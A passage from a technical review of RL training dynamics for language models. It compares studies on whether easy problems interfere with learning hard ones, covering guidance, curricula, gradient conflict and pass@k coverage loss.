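The same solutions were much less useful as text to imitate. When the researchers first trained the model to reproduce the full human solutions, pass@1 was 2.0% on the hard set and fell on AIME from the starting model's 48.1% to 33.9%. When they instead used each opening followed by a correct continuation that the model had written itself, pass@1 on the hard set was 5.1%. Human solutions are usually short and polished, unlike the long exploratory reasoning that these models rely on.

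### Does the remedy work by reducing interference?

Guidance raised pass@16 on the hard set by almost ten points even when the training set had no easy problems, so interference from them can't explain the gain. The gain probably came from the extra successes, which gave the model something to learn from.

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, found a similar benefit when they implemented the method independently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 595 mathematics problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts, again with no easy problems. Ordinary GRPO raised pass@1 on these problems from 0.7% to 1.0%, while guided training raised it to 6.8%. Pass@16 was 7.0% with ordinary GRPO and 13.2% with guided training. Models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters also solved more of the training problems with guided training.

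Those results support guidance as a remedy for missing signal, but they don't show whether it also reduces interference. Testing that would require a comparison that includes easy problems. In the original study, adding 1,000 easy problems lowered pass@1 by 11.3 points without guidance and by 1.5 points with it. Qu and colleagues take this as evidence that guidance counteracts ray interference.

Ray interference predicts such a result, because more frequent successes give a hard problem a larger gradient, which conflicting gradients from easy problems are less likely to outweigh. But dilution predicts much the same. If guidance lets the model learn a problem from far fewer rollouts, the model can still learn it after losing most of its practice on that problem.

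Guidance also raised the share of hard problems in the largest training mixture from about 20% to 34%, counting the guided versions. The share of unguided hard problems fell from about 20% to 17%, yet performance on them improved greatly. The low score without guidance therefore can't have come only from too few unguided rollouts, because those rollouts also contained too few successes.

Researchers could separate the explanations by sampling each hard problem until it produced a fixed number of successes, and giving it the same weight in the update whether or not easy problems were present. If the easy problems still slowed learning on the hard ones, neither missing signal nor dilution could be the reason.

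Agrawal and colleagues point out that guidance trains the model to do well with a hint, which is a different goal from doing well without one. They correct for this by comparing the probability of each token in a guided attempt with and without the hint, so that successes that depended heavily on the hint count for less. The corrected method averaged 31.7% pass@1 on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 30.3% for their version of POPE and 27.8% for ordinary GRPO.

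Their analysis also shows that an exact correction brings back much of the coupling that guidance had removed, because the total contribution of successes is again proportional to $p$, the solve rate without the hint. If $q$ is the solve rate with the hint, the correction multiplies the average weight of a guided success by $p/q$. With $p$ at 0.3% and $q$ at 30%, a guided success counts for a hundredth as much on average. In a single run with the 3-billion-parameter model, the corrected method reached only 1.3% on the hard training problems, while their version of POPE reached 6.1%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the two were close, at 6.2% and 6.8%.

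### The earlier version of the study

The first version of the work, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, submitted to ICLR 2026, drew the same conclusion from weaker evidence. The researchers trained a related model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO and tracked the share of problems it failed in all 16 attempts. That share fell at first, then began to rise. After about 150 steps, the model could no longer solve some problems it could solve before training. Over the same period, the share of problems it solved on every attempt kept growing.

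This result includes a decline in performance on hard problems, unlike the averages in the later mixture experiments. Interference predicts such a decline, while slow learning alone does not. But the submission does not compare training with and without easy problems, so the decline may have had another cause. For example, training repeatedly on the same problems might make a model's attempts less varied, whatever the mix of difficulties. The two versions of the study support different parts of the argument, but neither includes a single experiment showing that performance on hard problems declines with easy problems present and not without them.

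The earlier version also tested longer hints, giving the model the first quarter of the solution to every problem. This worked worse than using the shortest opening that gave the model a reasonable success rate. The share of unsolved problems fell no faster than in ordinary training, even though longer openings should produce more successes. The researchers suspect that a long hint turns some hard problems into easy ones, which then dominate training. Another possibility is that a model starting near the end of a solution learns little it can use at the beginning.

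### Similar results in other studies

Other studies have found parts of the same pattern and explained it differently. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in ordinary training, but by the twentieth pass through the data the model could no longer solve some of these. It also became unable to solve some problems that it could solve at the start, which can lower pass@256 overall even as other problems become solvable. These results support the observation that models lose hard problems during training, but the paper does not identify easy problems as the cause.

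*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) attributes the limited gains from one kind of synthetic problem in mixed-difficulty training to interference between tasks. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,036 questions of a single difficulty and compared it with a model trained on the same number of mixed-difficulty questions. Training only on medium questions gave comparable or better results overall. Training only on hard questions led to much slower learning and lower scores on a coding benchmark, which the researchers attribute to sparse rewards. Even if easy questions interfered with harder ones in the mixture, removing them did not make hard-only training better than mixed training.

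*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent check on the mixture experiment. Training on mixed mathematics problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones, while hard problems did more to extend the range of problems the model could solve. However, long training on hard problems made the model forget easy ones. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the slow progress on hard problems to the model's reliance on what it learned before reinforcement learning, which would slow progress even without easy problems in the mix. Easy problems can also help. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found that a model with no successes on a hard task began to learn it only after they added easier examples.

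## Experiments where easy problems unlock hard ones

Sometimes a model learns hard problems only because easier ones are in the training set. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model a puzzle that it never solved, and training on that puzzle alone failed with four algorithms. When they added easier versions of the puzzle, the simplest of the four succeeded. Qu and colleagues found the opposite with mathematics problems, so whether easy problems help or hurt must depend on something about the tasks or the models.

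### A puzzle with no reward

The puzzle uses a star-shaped graph, with separate branches running outwards from a central node. The prompt lists the graph's connections, and the model has to name the nodes on the path from the centre to the end of one branch. In the target version, the graph has ten branches and each path has ten nodes. The puzzle needs no outside knowledge, and the researchers can set its difficulty exactly.

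Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved the target version, so it apparently couldn't follow even a single branch to its end without a mistake. A model that could do so would succeed a tenth of the time by guessing which branch to follow.

The first algorithm was Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward as GRPO does but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It had no successes to learn from and made no progress, as expected. The other three methods aim to get more out of rare rewards:

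- VinePPO scores each step of a solution by how much it changes the success rate of further attempts from that point.
- Progress Rewards does the same, but a second model, the prover, makes the further attempts.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning trains the model to succeed at least once in several attempts, which should make its attempts more varied.

All four methods worked on a much easier version of the task with three branches and paths of three nodes, which the starting model solved about 20% of the time. On the target task, the success rate stayed at zero for all four, even though the researchers ran VinePPO and Progress Rewards about five times as long as the others.

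VinePPO failed because it still needs some attempts to succeed. If no attempt succeeds either before or after a step, the step gets a score of zero. Progress Rewards has the same problem when the prover is weak, so Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that could already solve most target puzzles. These gave non-zero scores to 50–60% of steps, but the model still didn't learn, and its responses often decayed into repeated words or characters. They suspect that the provers' behaviour was too different from the model's own.

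When nearly all attempts fail, best-of-N-aware fine-tuning gives the failed ones very large negative weights, which also led to repetitive output. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the repetition, but the model still solved nothing. The researchers had to write their own code for some of these methods, so the original versions might have done better.

### Which easier graphs helped

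The researchers then returned to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training data, mixing the target puzzles with easier ones in equal parts.

| Easier graphs added | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Target never solved |
| 5 branches, 5 nodes per path | About 85% of target puzzles solved |
| 2 branches, 5 nodes per path | Target not learned, training reward stuck near 0.5 |
| 5 branches, 2 nodes per path | Target not learned, training reward stuck near 0.5 |
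| All three kinds | Target learned, training reward reached 1.0 |

To solve the useful graphs reliably, the model has to follow a branch to its end, detect that it is the wrong one, go back and try another. The same procedure solves the target, which has more branches and longer paths.

The other two kinds reward a shortcut. After training with two-branch graphs, the model often explored only two branches before it answered, even when the graph had ten. In graphs with two-node paths, the destination is directly connected to the centre, so the model can look up the answer in the list without searching. The model trained with these graphs showed no sign of backtracking on the harder ones. Both models solved the easy half of the training set and none of the other half, which explains the average reward of about 0.5.

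Prakash and Buvanesh believe, based on the models' written reasoning, that easy problems teach the model whole sequences of actions, such as following a branch and returning, so it can search for a solution among a few such sequences instead of among all possible strings of tokens.

In the same study, a model trained only on the easy graphs, with five branches and five-node paths, solved about 65% of the target puzzles without practising any of them. This positive transfer lets the target puzzles provide the training signal that was missing, because at a 65% solve rate about 88% of groups of five rollouts (the study's group size) contain both successes and failures.

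The two failed mixtures resemble ray interference because the reward rose on easy puzzles and stalled on hard ones. But the model had also failed when trained on the target alone, so a lack of signal is enough to explain the result. The shortcuts may still have made a proper search less likely. If so, the harm was not lasting, because the mixture of all three kinds contained the same shortcut puzzles and only a quarter of its puzzles were target puzzles. If the model had learned everything except the target, its reward would have stopped at 0.75.

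One of the two unhelpful kinds of graph has long enough paths but too few branches, and the other has enough branches but no depth. The researchers did not test these two kinds together without the five-by-five graphs, so the experiments don't show whether the model could learn the two halves of the search separately and combine them.

### Same difficulty, different strategy

The unhelpful star graphs were easier than the useful ones and also called for a different strategy, so either difference could explain the failure. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the two. It used programming puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots that carry strips of coloured tape. The model has to write a sorting program in a language the researchers invented, so it can't have seen solutions. In the target family, the program must accept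 any tape that contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a pass@128 of 0% on this family.

The researchers trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on the target. One family involved matching patterns of colours. The other treated the colours as binary digits and involved checks such as whether the number on the tape was at least 27. The two families had been about equally hard on average for four language models. The model almost completely mastered the target after training on the pattern puzzles, but its success rate levelled off at a low value after training on the number puzzles.

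Sun and colleagues conclude that a curriculum must match the target's structure as well as its difficulty. Their experiment is the most direct test of shared strategy so far, but it compares only one pair of families, and they identified the shared strategy by looking at the puzzles.

A similar limit appeared in a second set of tasks, where the model writes programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model trained on six separate skills, such as handling a rotating container or adding gravity. It then solved 60–70% of some problems that combined two of these skills, up from almost none before training. On problems that depend on a new kind of solution, such as recognising that a ball will repeat the same path forever, its success rate stayed near zero.

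### Long delays without any easy problems

Sun and colleagues also got the model to solve the colour-sequence puzzles without using an easier family of puzzles. They first rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. On its own, this reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, and the model still produced almost no complete solutions. They then rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 more steps the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

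Sun and colleagues call this "grokking", a term from supervised learning for sudden improvement long after training seems to have stalled. That training set had no easy problems, so they can't have caused the delay. Interference among the puzzles within the family might have contributed, but coupling alone can produce a long delay followed by a sudden rise. In the two-task model without the shared bias, a task that starts at 0.1% takes about 1,000 units of time to reach 50%, and about 900 of those pass before it reaches 1%. The jump therefore need not be a sudden discovery of the key strategy, which is how Sun and colleagues describe it.

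If rare successes are the bottleneck, reusing them should shorten the delay. When a puzzle came up again, the researchers added up to three stored solutions to the new attempts, and the jump came earlier. The final approach to full success was slower, perhaps because the stored solutions came from older versions of the policy. On a harder puzzle family, warming up with partial credit did not lead to any complete solutions.

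### How large a gap can training cross?

The multiplication experiments in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* test the difficulty gap more cleanly, because the method stays the same as the numbers get longer. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers.

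When the training set included every length from three to nine digits, the model learned the lengths one after another and made some progress even on the longest. With only three, six and nine digits, it never solved a nine-digit problem. Dilution can't explain this difference, because the model did better when nine-digit problems made up a smaller share of the training set (a seventh rather than a third).

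The difficulty of the easiest problems matters as well as the size of the steps between levels. In the equation experiments of Ran-Milo and colleagues, training on a full range of levels worked far better than training only on hard systems. Every answer in these experiments is 0 or 1, so the 52.9% accuracy after hard-only training was barely better than guessing. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy was 50.2% after hard-only training and 99.3% after training on the full range.

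A control experiment compared training on difficulty levels 5, 10 and 15 with training on levels 13, 14 and 15. Both sets had three levels and the same training budget, and level-15 problems were equally diluted in each. Accuracy at level 15 was 96.8% with the first set and 52.9% with the second. Small steps between levels did not help when even the lowest level was too hard to learn. Training only on very simple systems also failed, so easy problems can be too far from the target difficulty to help.

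In the bouncing-ball tasks, the benefit of training on easy problems shrank gradually as the test problems got harder. After training only on the easiest of four levels, the model solved 70–85% of problems at that level, 50–75% at the second, 15–50% at the third and less than 10% at the fourth.

### Does the order matter?

In most of these experiments, the easy and hard problems were in the same training set from the start. A stricter curriculum would order them from easy to hard. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from this ordering in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*. They trained six models on arithmetic word problems and on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They compared five schedules, including random order, easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy, with the same number of updates for each.

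Training on easier problems raised accuracy on much harder ones, and the order of the problems made almost no difference to the final results. For one type of arithmetic problem, the smaller Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, trained on examples with up to 10 given quantities. Its accuracy on problems with 16 or more rose from 0% to 53% with random order and to 52% with the easy-to-hard schedule.

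However, most of the problems in these training sets were already solvable at the start. That Llama model began with 39% accuracy on the hardest level of one arithmetic set and 4% on the hardest level of the other. An ordered curriculum might matter more if part of the training set gave no reward at first. It might also save computation early in training by avoiding rollouts on problems the model can't yet solve. Mordig and colleagues compared final accuracy and point out that order might instead affect how fast the model learns.

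Training strictly from easy to hard can be worse than mixing difficulty levels. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 107-million-parameter model from scratch on short stories about people and objects, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. They could make problems harder by lengthening the chain of events or by adding distracting events. With the same total budget, mixing all levels gave larger average gains in pass@128 than a three-stage easy-to-hard schedule, which beat a six-stage one. The staged schedules helped on harder problems but did worse elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues suggest that each new stage overwrites some earlier learning and that the model uses part of the budget to adapt to the new problems.

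Covering long chains and distractions together also worked better than covering only one. The star-graph result is similar, since the useful easy graphs had both several branches and some depth.

Even in this artificial setting, transfer was sometimes negative. When the model had to work out a missing earlier event from later ones, training improved pass@128 at the levels it covered but lowered it on average at other levels. The loss was statistically significant for 6 of the 10 training mixtures. For the other three types of reasoning, gains at untrained levels were about 50–70% as large as at trained levels. Interference could have caused the losses, but pass@128 can also fall because a model's attempts become less varied.

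### From puzzles to varied mathematics

Learning easy multiplication is a step towards learning hard multiplication. Problems in a typical mathematics set don't build on each other in this way, which could explain why Qu and colleagues found that easy problems hindered learning on hard ones, while the puzzle studies found that they helped.

However, *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) found that easier problems can help in varied mathematics too. The researchers selected problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, the same threshold Qu and colleagues used. Training on these problems alone soon stalled. A second copy of the model then acted as a teacher, writing new problems with answers. A student copy trained on them briefly, and the teacher earned a reward if the student improved on the original hard problems.

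Compared with training on hard problems alone, adding the best of the teacher's problems raised pass@32 by 9.3 percentage points on the MATH collection and by 4.2 points on the HARP collection. The resulting scores were about 2 and 1.5 times the hard-only scores. Larger groups of rollouts on the hard problems did not produce the same gains, so extra computation alone doesn't explain them.

The teacher's problems were selected because they improved the student, so this result doesn't show that a typical easy problem would help. Only about a third of them had correct answers, so some of the gain may have come from something more general than mathematical skill. Difficulty alone was again a poor guide to which problems would help. A different teacher, rewarded for writing problems that the student solved about half the time, gave correct answers more often (55%) but wrote less varied problems,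 and its students did worse.

One possible way to reconcile these results with those of Qu and colleagues is that the studies measured different things. Easy problems may slow a model's progress on the hard problems it trains on, as Qu and colleagues found, but still teach skills that help with new ones.

The other possibility is that the outcome depends on whether the model can learn the hard problems without easy ones. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, the model could do so, and adding easy problems could dilute or interfere with its progress. Training only on hard problems achieved almost nothing with the star graphs, five-digit multiplication and the level-15 equations, and it soon stalled on the MATH problems. In these cases, easy problems could supply the missing training signal, and there was little progress for them to disrupt.

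This second explanation fits all these experiments but is still a conjecture. Researchers could test it by training several models on the same set of easy and hard problems, choosing models that differ in how often they solve the hard ones at the start. If the conjecture is right, the easy problems should help the weakest models and slow down the stronger ones.

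## Measuring what moves inside a model during training

Qu and colleagues found that an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on a hard one, and they inferred a conflict from the learning curves. Gradients and solution probabilities can give more direct evidence. If a hard problem provides no signal, its gradient is zero. If the model is just learning it slowly, its gradient is small, but updates on other problems don't counteract it. Under interference, updates on easy problems make correct solutions to the hard one less likely.

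### Following saved solutions through training

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, measured how practice on one problem changes a model's solutions to others. Write $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability of response $y$ to problem $x$. After a small step of size $\eta$ on that response, the log-probability of a response $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by about

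$$\eta\,A(x,y)\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x),\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'|x')\big\rangle$$

where $A$ is the advantage. Calculating these inner products for a large model is very expensive, so the researchers measured the change itself. Before training, they sampled and saved four responses to each training problem. During training, they checked whether the saved correct responses were becoming more or less likely.

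They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The run had 500 steps of 64 problems each, or 32,000 in all, so the model practised each problem at most once. Nearly all of the change in a problem's saved solutions must therefore have come from updates on other problems.

As training went on, the saved correct solutions became less likely and each update affected them more. Average pass@1 on four mathematics benchmarks kept rising, but average pass@256 fell below its starting value after about 300 steps. The researchers found the same pattern, which they call negative interference, in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

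A saved solution can become less likely even while the model gets better at the problem. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, each with a probability of 25%, and training changes these to 85% and 1%. The solve rate has risen from 50% to 86%, yet the average log-probability of the two solutions has fallen by 1.0. In general, if the solve rate goes from $p$ to $p'$, the average change over the old correct solutions is

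$$\log\frac{p'}{p}-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q')$$

Here $q$ and $q'$ are the old and new distributions over correct solutions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. The second term lowers the result whenever the model changes how it solves a problem, even if it now solves the problem more often.

Pass@k avoids this ambiguity, because on a single problem it depends only on the solve rate. The drop in pass@256 therefore means that solve rates fell on some benchmark problems. But the model did not train on those problems, so the drop doesn't show that learning easy training problems interfered with learning hard ones.

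Nguyen, La and colleagues also compared pairs of checkpoints from the same run and found that larger falls in the likelihood of correct solutions went with larger falls in pass@128. They conclude that interference is a key cause of the lost coverage. But both quantities tend to drift in one direction during a run, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other.

### Which problems gain and which lose

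The same study compared the benchmark problems on which accuracy improved most with those on which it declined most. The starting model had already given its correct solutions a fairly high probability on the problems that improved, and a lower one on those that declined. The researchers call this a winner-take-all effect. The comparison used 64 problems in each group on two benchmarks but only three in each group on the two AIME competitions, so the AIME results are weak evidence.

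The Qwen2.5-Math models can reason either in ordinary language or by writing Python code. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, but code was more accurate on Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative science questions. During training, the models almost entirely stopped using code.

A general preference for language over code works much like the shared bias in the two-task model, since it helps in one context and hurts in another. But Minerva was not part of training, so no reward pushed the models back towards code. In ray interference, the neglected task is part of training, and its reward does push the model back towards it, though very weakly.

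To counter the effect, the researchers designed SELF, a method that trains only on problems where the model's most likely response is wrong and penalizes the model for forgetting the starting model's responses. The table gives the Minerva results in percent.

| Model | Pass@1: start | GRPO | SELF | Pass@256: start | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8 | 24.0 | 23.1 | 70.7 | 65.1 | 68.8 |
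| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6 | 29.4 | 30.4 | 66.9 | 60.7 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.3 | 15.8 | 17.0 | 49.3 | 50.7 | 57.4 |

GRPO lowered the score at the largest number of attempts in 10 of the 12 pairings of three models with four benchmarks. SELF scored higher than GRPO in all 12 and higher than the starting model in nine. After GRPO, the 7B model had lower coverage on Minerva than the 1.5B model, although its pass@1 was higher.

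If training on easy problems reduces coverage, removing them should help, and it seems to here. But SELF also adds the penalty, which could preserve coverage even with the easy problems left in. A more direct test would group the saved solutions by the problems' starting solve rates, then train with and without the easy problems.

### Staying close to the starting model

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, by the same first author and a partly different team, offers another explanation. In this account, a model relies on features, or internal ways of representing a problem, that it learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning barely changes these features, so the model improves on problems where they already work well and makes little progress on others. This could happen even if training on easy problems didn't interfere with learning hard ones.

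The researchers tested this by replacing each trained model with a linear approximation around its starting point. If $z_\theta(x)$ are the scores that a softmax turns into next-token probabilities, and $\theta_0$ are the starting parameters, the approximation is

$$z_{\text{lin}}(x)=z_{\theta_0}(x)+\nabla_\theta z_{\theta_0}(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The approximation uses the trained parameters but assumes that each parameter's effect on the scores stayed constant throughout training. For four published models trained with reinforcement learning, the KL divergence between the real model and its approximation was 0.04 to 0.13. For two models trained with supervised finetuning, it was 12.7 and 17.9. The internal activations of the reinforcement-learning models also changed much less.

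Two of these models started from the same base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The one trained with reinforcement learning had a divergence of 0.04, and the one trained with supervised finetuning had a divergence of 17.9. Even this comparison does not control for how far each method moved the parameters. Any smooth network is approximately linear over a short enough distance, so the small divergence may only mean that reinforcement learning changed the parameters very little.

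Near-linearity doesn't rule out ray interference either. In the two-task model, the scores are exactly linear in the parameters, so this divergence would be zero, yet its training has extremely long plateaus. The test shows that the model hardly changes how it represents problems, but not whether the problems' gradients conflict.

### Recognising rare digits

In another experiment from the same study, the researchers pretrained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and controlled how often each digit appeared in the data. The frequency of the $i$-th most common digit was proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. In the main comparison, $\beta$ was 1.2, so the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then trained the network with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for the right digit and 0 otherwise.

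Training that favoured the common digits, or used all digits equally, lowered the pretrained network's pass@k. Training that favoured the rare digits raised it at first and lowered it later, as the network forgot the common ones. When the network started from random parameters, none of the three training sets lowered pass@k. More uneven pretraining also delayed learning on the rare digits and reduced the number of parameters that reinforcement learning changed.

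Nguyen and colleagues attribute the losses to features that suit the common digits. But pretraining also gives the common digits a head start in accuracy, while a randomly initialised network is bad at all ten. Ray interference requires such a head start, so it predicts much the same results. The researchers could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the pretrained features and resetting only the output layer, which would roughly equalise the starting accuracies. If pass@k still fell, the features would be the more likely cause.

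### Training on hard problems alone

Their experiment with language models distinguishes between the explanations better. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH collection. They then gave the trained model 64 attempts at each problem, dropped the problems it never solved, and grouped the rest by how often it solved them. Finally, they trained a separate copy of the original model on each group.

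The hard groups were the problems the model was still bad at after training on the full mixture. Training on them alone improved its performance very little, so interference from easy problems can't be the main reason for the slow progress. The hard problems might still interfere with one another.

The model that Qu and colleagues used, by contrast, improved on hard problems when it trained on them alone. It was slightly larger, and its attempts could be about ten times as long. Removing easy problems may help only if the model can learn the hard ones.

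Hard-only training barely improved results on the training problems, but it slightly raised pass@128 on two of three benchmarks. The table gives the benchmark scores, in percent, after 512 steps, and includes a repeat on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that left out easy-only training.

| Training set | Qwen: OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 | Llama: OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
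| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 | 61.0 | 51.4 | 91.3 |
| All problems | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 | 50.4 | 51.0 | 83.4 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 | 57.8 | 51.6 | 89.1 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 | – | – | – |

The gains over the starting Qwen model are too small to mean much. The gain on MATH-500 is 0.2 points, or one problem out of 500. The gain on OlympiadBench is 1.1 points, and each setting had only one run. With Llama, hard-only training lowered the score by 3.2 points on OlympiadBench and 2.2 on MATH-500.

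The comparison with training on all problems is more consistent. Hard-only training did better in all six cases, by as much as 7.4 points. Many groups on hard problems give no training signal, so part of the reason may be that the model stays closer to where it started and loses less coverage.

But small changes can't explain everything. On benchmark problems the starting model had never solved, pass@128 kept rising during hard-only training, so the model learned something it could use on new problems. Extending the run from 512 to 2,048 steps lowered overall pass@k because training on hard problems made the model forget easier ones, which is the reverse of what ray interference predicts for a mixed run.

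### Hard problems that resist extra successes

Chen and colleagues also removed the easy problems, training Qwen2.5-0.5B only on those it had sometimes solved in training but failed to learn. They used 64 rollouts per problem instead of eight, which gave the model more successes on these hard problems, but the average reward hardly improved.

In another experiment, every group contained exactly one correct and seven wrong rollouts, with earlier successes reused where necessary. The resistant problems still improved more slowly than other initially hard problems. Supervised training on correct solutions from a larger model didn't help much either. This result counts against ray interference as the explanation, because ray interference requires on-policy training.

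Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, retrained the same model five times and found that the resistant problems did improve. Their average reward rose by 0.04 per 100 steps, compared with 0.11 for the hard problems that Chen and colleagues had counted as learned and 0.38 for easy ones. In a separate evaluation with 256 attempts per problem, solve rates on the resistant problems rose by 12 to 13 percentage points over 120 steps. These problems are therefore better described as slow to learn than as unlearnable, at least in this setup, which used shorter responses and a different subset of the data.

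Chakma and colleagues tested whether a lack of signal explained the slow progress by counting how often each problem produced both correct and wrong rollouts. This happened 2.1 times per run for the average resistant problem, 3.1 times for the average learned one and 5.3 times for the average easy one. Less frequent signal therefore explains part of the difference. But 22% of the resistant problems produced a signal at least as often as the average learned problem and still improved slowly.

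When a resistant problem did produce a signal, GRPO multiplied its advantages by a factor about 17% larger than for an easy problem, so GRPO's scaling was not holding these problems back. The model may have learned little from its successes on them, but Chakma and colleagues couldn't test this because they had not stored the responses.

### Do the gradients point in opposite directions?

The gradient of a problem's solve rate is parallel to the average gradient of its successful rollouts, so the cosine between two such averages can distinguish transfer from interference. Chen and colleagues estimated these averages for 100 problems of each kind, sampling 1,000 rollouts per problem and keeping the correct ones. (They also averaged over the tokens in each response, which makes the relationship approximate.)

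Easy problems had similar gradients, with cosine similarities above 0.7. The resistant problems had much lower similarities with easy problems, with learned problems and with one another. Even when GPT-5 wrote new problems designed to require the same strategy, their gradients were often different. Low similarity indicates weak transfer, but interference would require negative cosines.

Chen and colleagues also looked for conflict between correct and wrong rollouts, both within a problem and across the training set, and found little. Their test checks whether training on wrong rollouts cancels what the model learns from correct ones, which is a separate question from whether easy and hard problems conflict.

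Noise makes the resistant problems look more unusual than they are. Their gradient estimates average fewer successes, so random variation makes up more of each estimate, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. Suppose two problems' true gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the variance of a single rollout's gradient is ten times the squared length of the true gradient. The measured cosine would be about 0.69 with 65 successes for each problem, but about 0.36 with eight.

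In Chakma and colleagues' data, easy problems had a median of 65 successes and resistant problems had a median of eight. Easy problems appeared 2.3 times as similar to one another as resistant ones did. When the researchers used 11 successes for every problem, the ratio fell to 1.5 (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.88). Only 28 of the 71 resistant problems had enough successes for this comparison, and these were presumably the easier ones. Even so, part of the original gap was a measurement effect.

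*GUPO* (2026) reports that during GRPO training, 262 of 563 pairs of problems that shared an update (46.5%) had conflicting gradients, meaning that their cosine similarity was negative. Unrelated gradients would have a negative cosine similarity about half the time, so this share is hard to interpret without knowing how large the negative values are and whether they occur mainly between easy and hard problems.

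There is a theoretical reason to expect small cosines between unrelated tasks. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) assumes that the gradient of every response contains a large common part $\mu$, plus a part of its own, $\varepsilon_i$. Supervised training averages the gradients, so $\mu$ remains and dominates the update for each task. GRPO weights each response by its advantage $A_i$, and the advantages in a group add up to zero, so

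$$\sum_i A_i(\mu+\varepsilon_i)=\sum_i A_i\varepsilon_i$$

Only the individual parts remain, so any overlap between two tasks has to come from them. The result depends on the assumed common part, and it limits both how much tasks can help each other and how much they can interfere.

### How unequal are the gradients?

Even a small conflict can do harm if one gradient is much longer than the other. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, measured gradient lengths while training three language models with GRPO. One mixture of tasks combined programming, number puzzles, mathematics and financial questions. Another combined basic arithmetic with two harder mathematics sets. They sampled every task equally often, so data set size could not cause the imbalance in gradient length.

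With Qwen2.5-7B, the squared gradient length for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics. In the other mixture, the squared length for arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the harder sets, so the gradient itself was up to 5.7 times as long. If one task's gradient is 5.7 times as long as another's, the task with the shorter gradient gets worse whenever the cosine between the two gradients is below about −0.17. A winner-take-all region could therefore arise from much milder conflict than in the two-task model, where the cosine is −0.5.

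The imbalance in gradient length between tasks did not match how much the model was learning on each. Programming had the longest gradients but some of the smallest gains. Arithmetic kept the longest gradients in its mixture even after most of its improvement had happened. When Wu and colleagues gave tasks with longer gradients more of the training data, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, by up to 3.7 percentage points. Differences in reward, advantage or response length did not explain the imbalance.

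Coupling alone would instead predict a shorter gradient for arithmetic, because it is nearly solved. Under GRPO, the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 0.14 at a solve rate of 98% and 0.49 at 60%. But this prediction assumes that everything else is equal, which is not true between different kinds of tasks. A task whose gradients are naturally long can dominate training even when the model has almost nothing left to learn from it.

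Some of that length may also be noise, because the squared length of a gradient estimated from a few rollouts includes random variation between batches. A long gradient that points in a different direction each time would produce little learning, which might explain why length and progress were so poorly related. Unlike interference, such noise wouldn't steadily lower performance on a hard task.

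Within a single subject, gradient lengths follow the coupling more closely. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH and grouped problems by how often the model failed them. Gradients on easy problems started large and shrank as the model mastered them, while those on hard problems started small, and the model improved slowly on these problems and often never solved them. Nguyen and colleagues also found smaller gradients on harder MATH problems.

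Zhou and colleagues attribute the slow progress on hard problems mainly to how rarely the model finds a correct solution. Their measurements support coupling but don't test for interference, because the length of one problem's gradient doesn't show how training on that problem affects another.

### What a model learns from lucky successes

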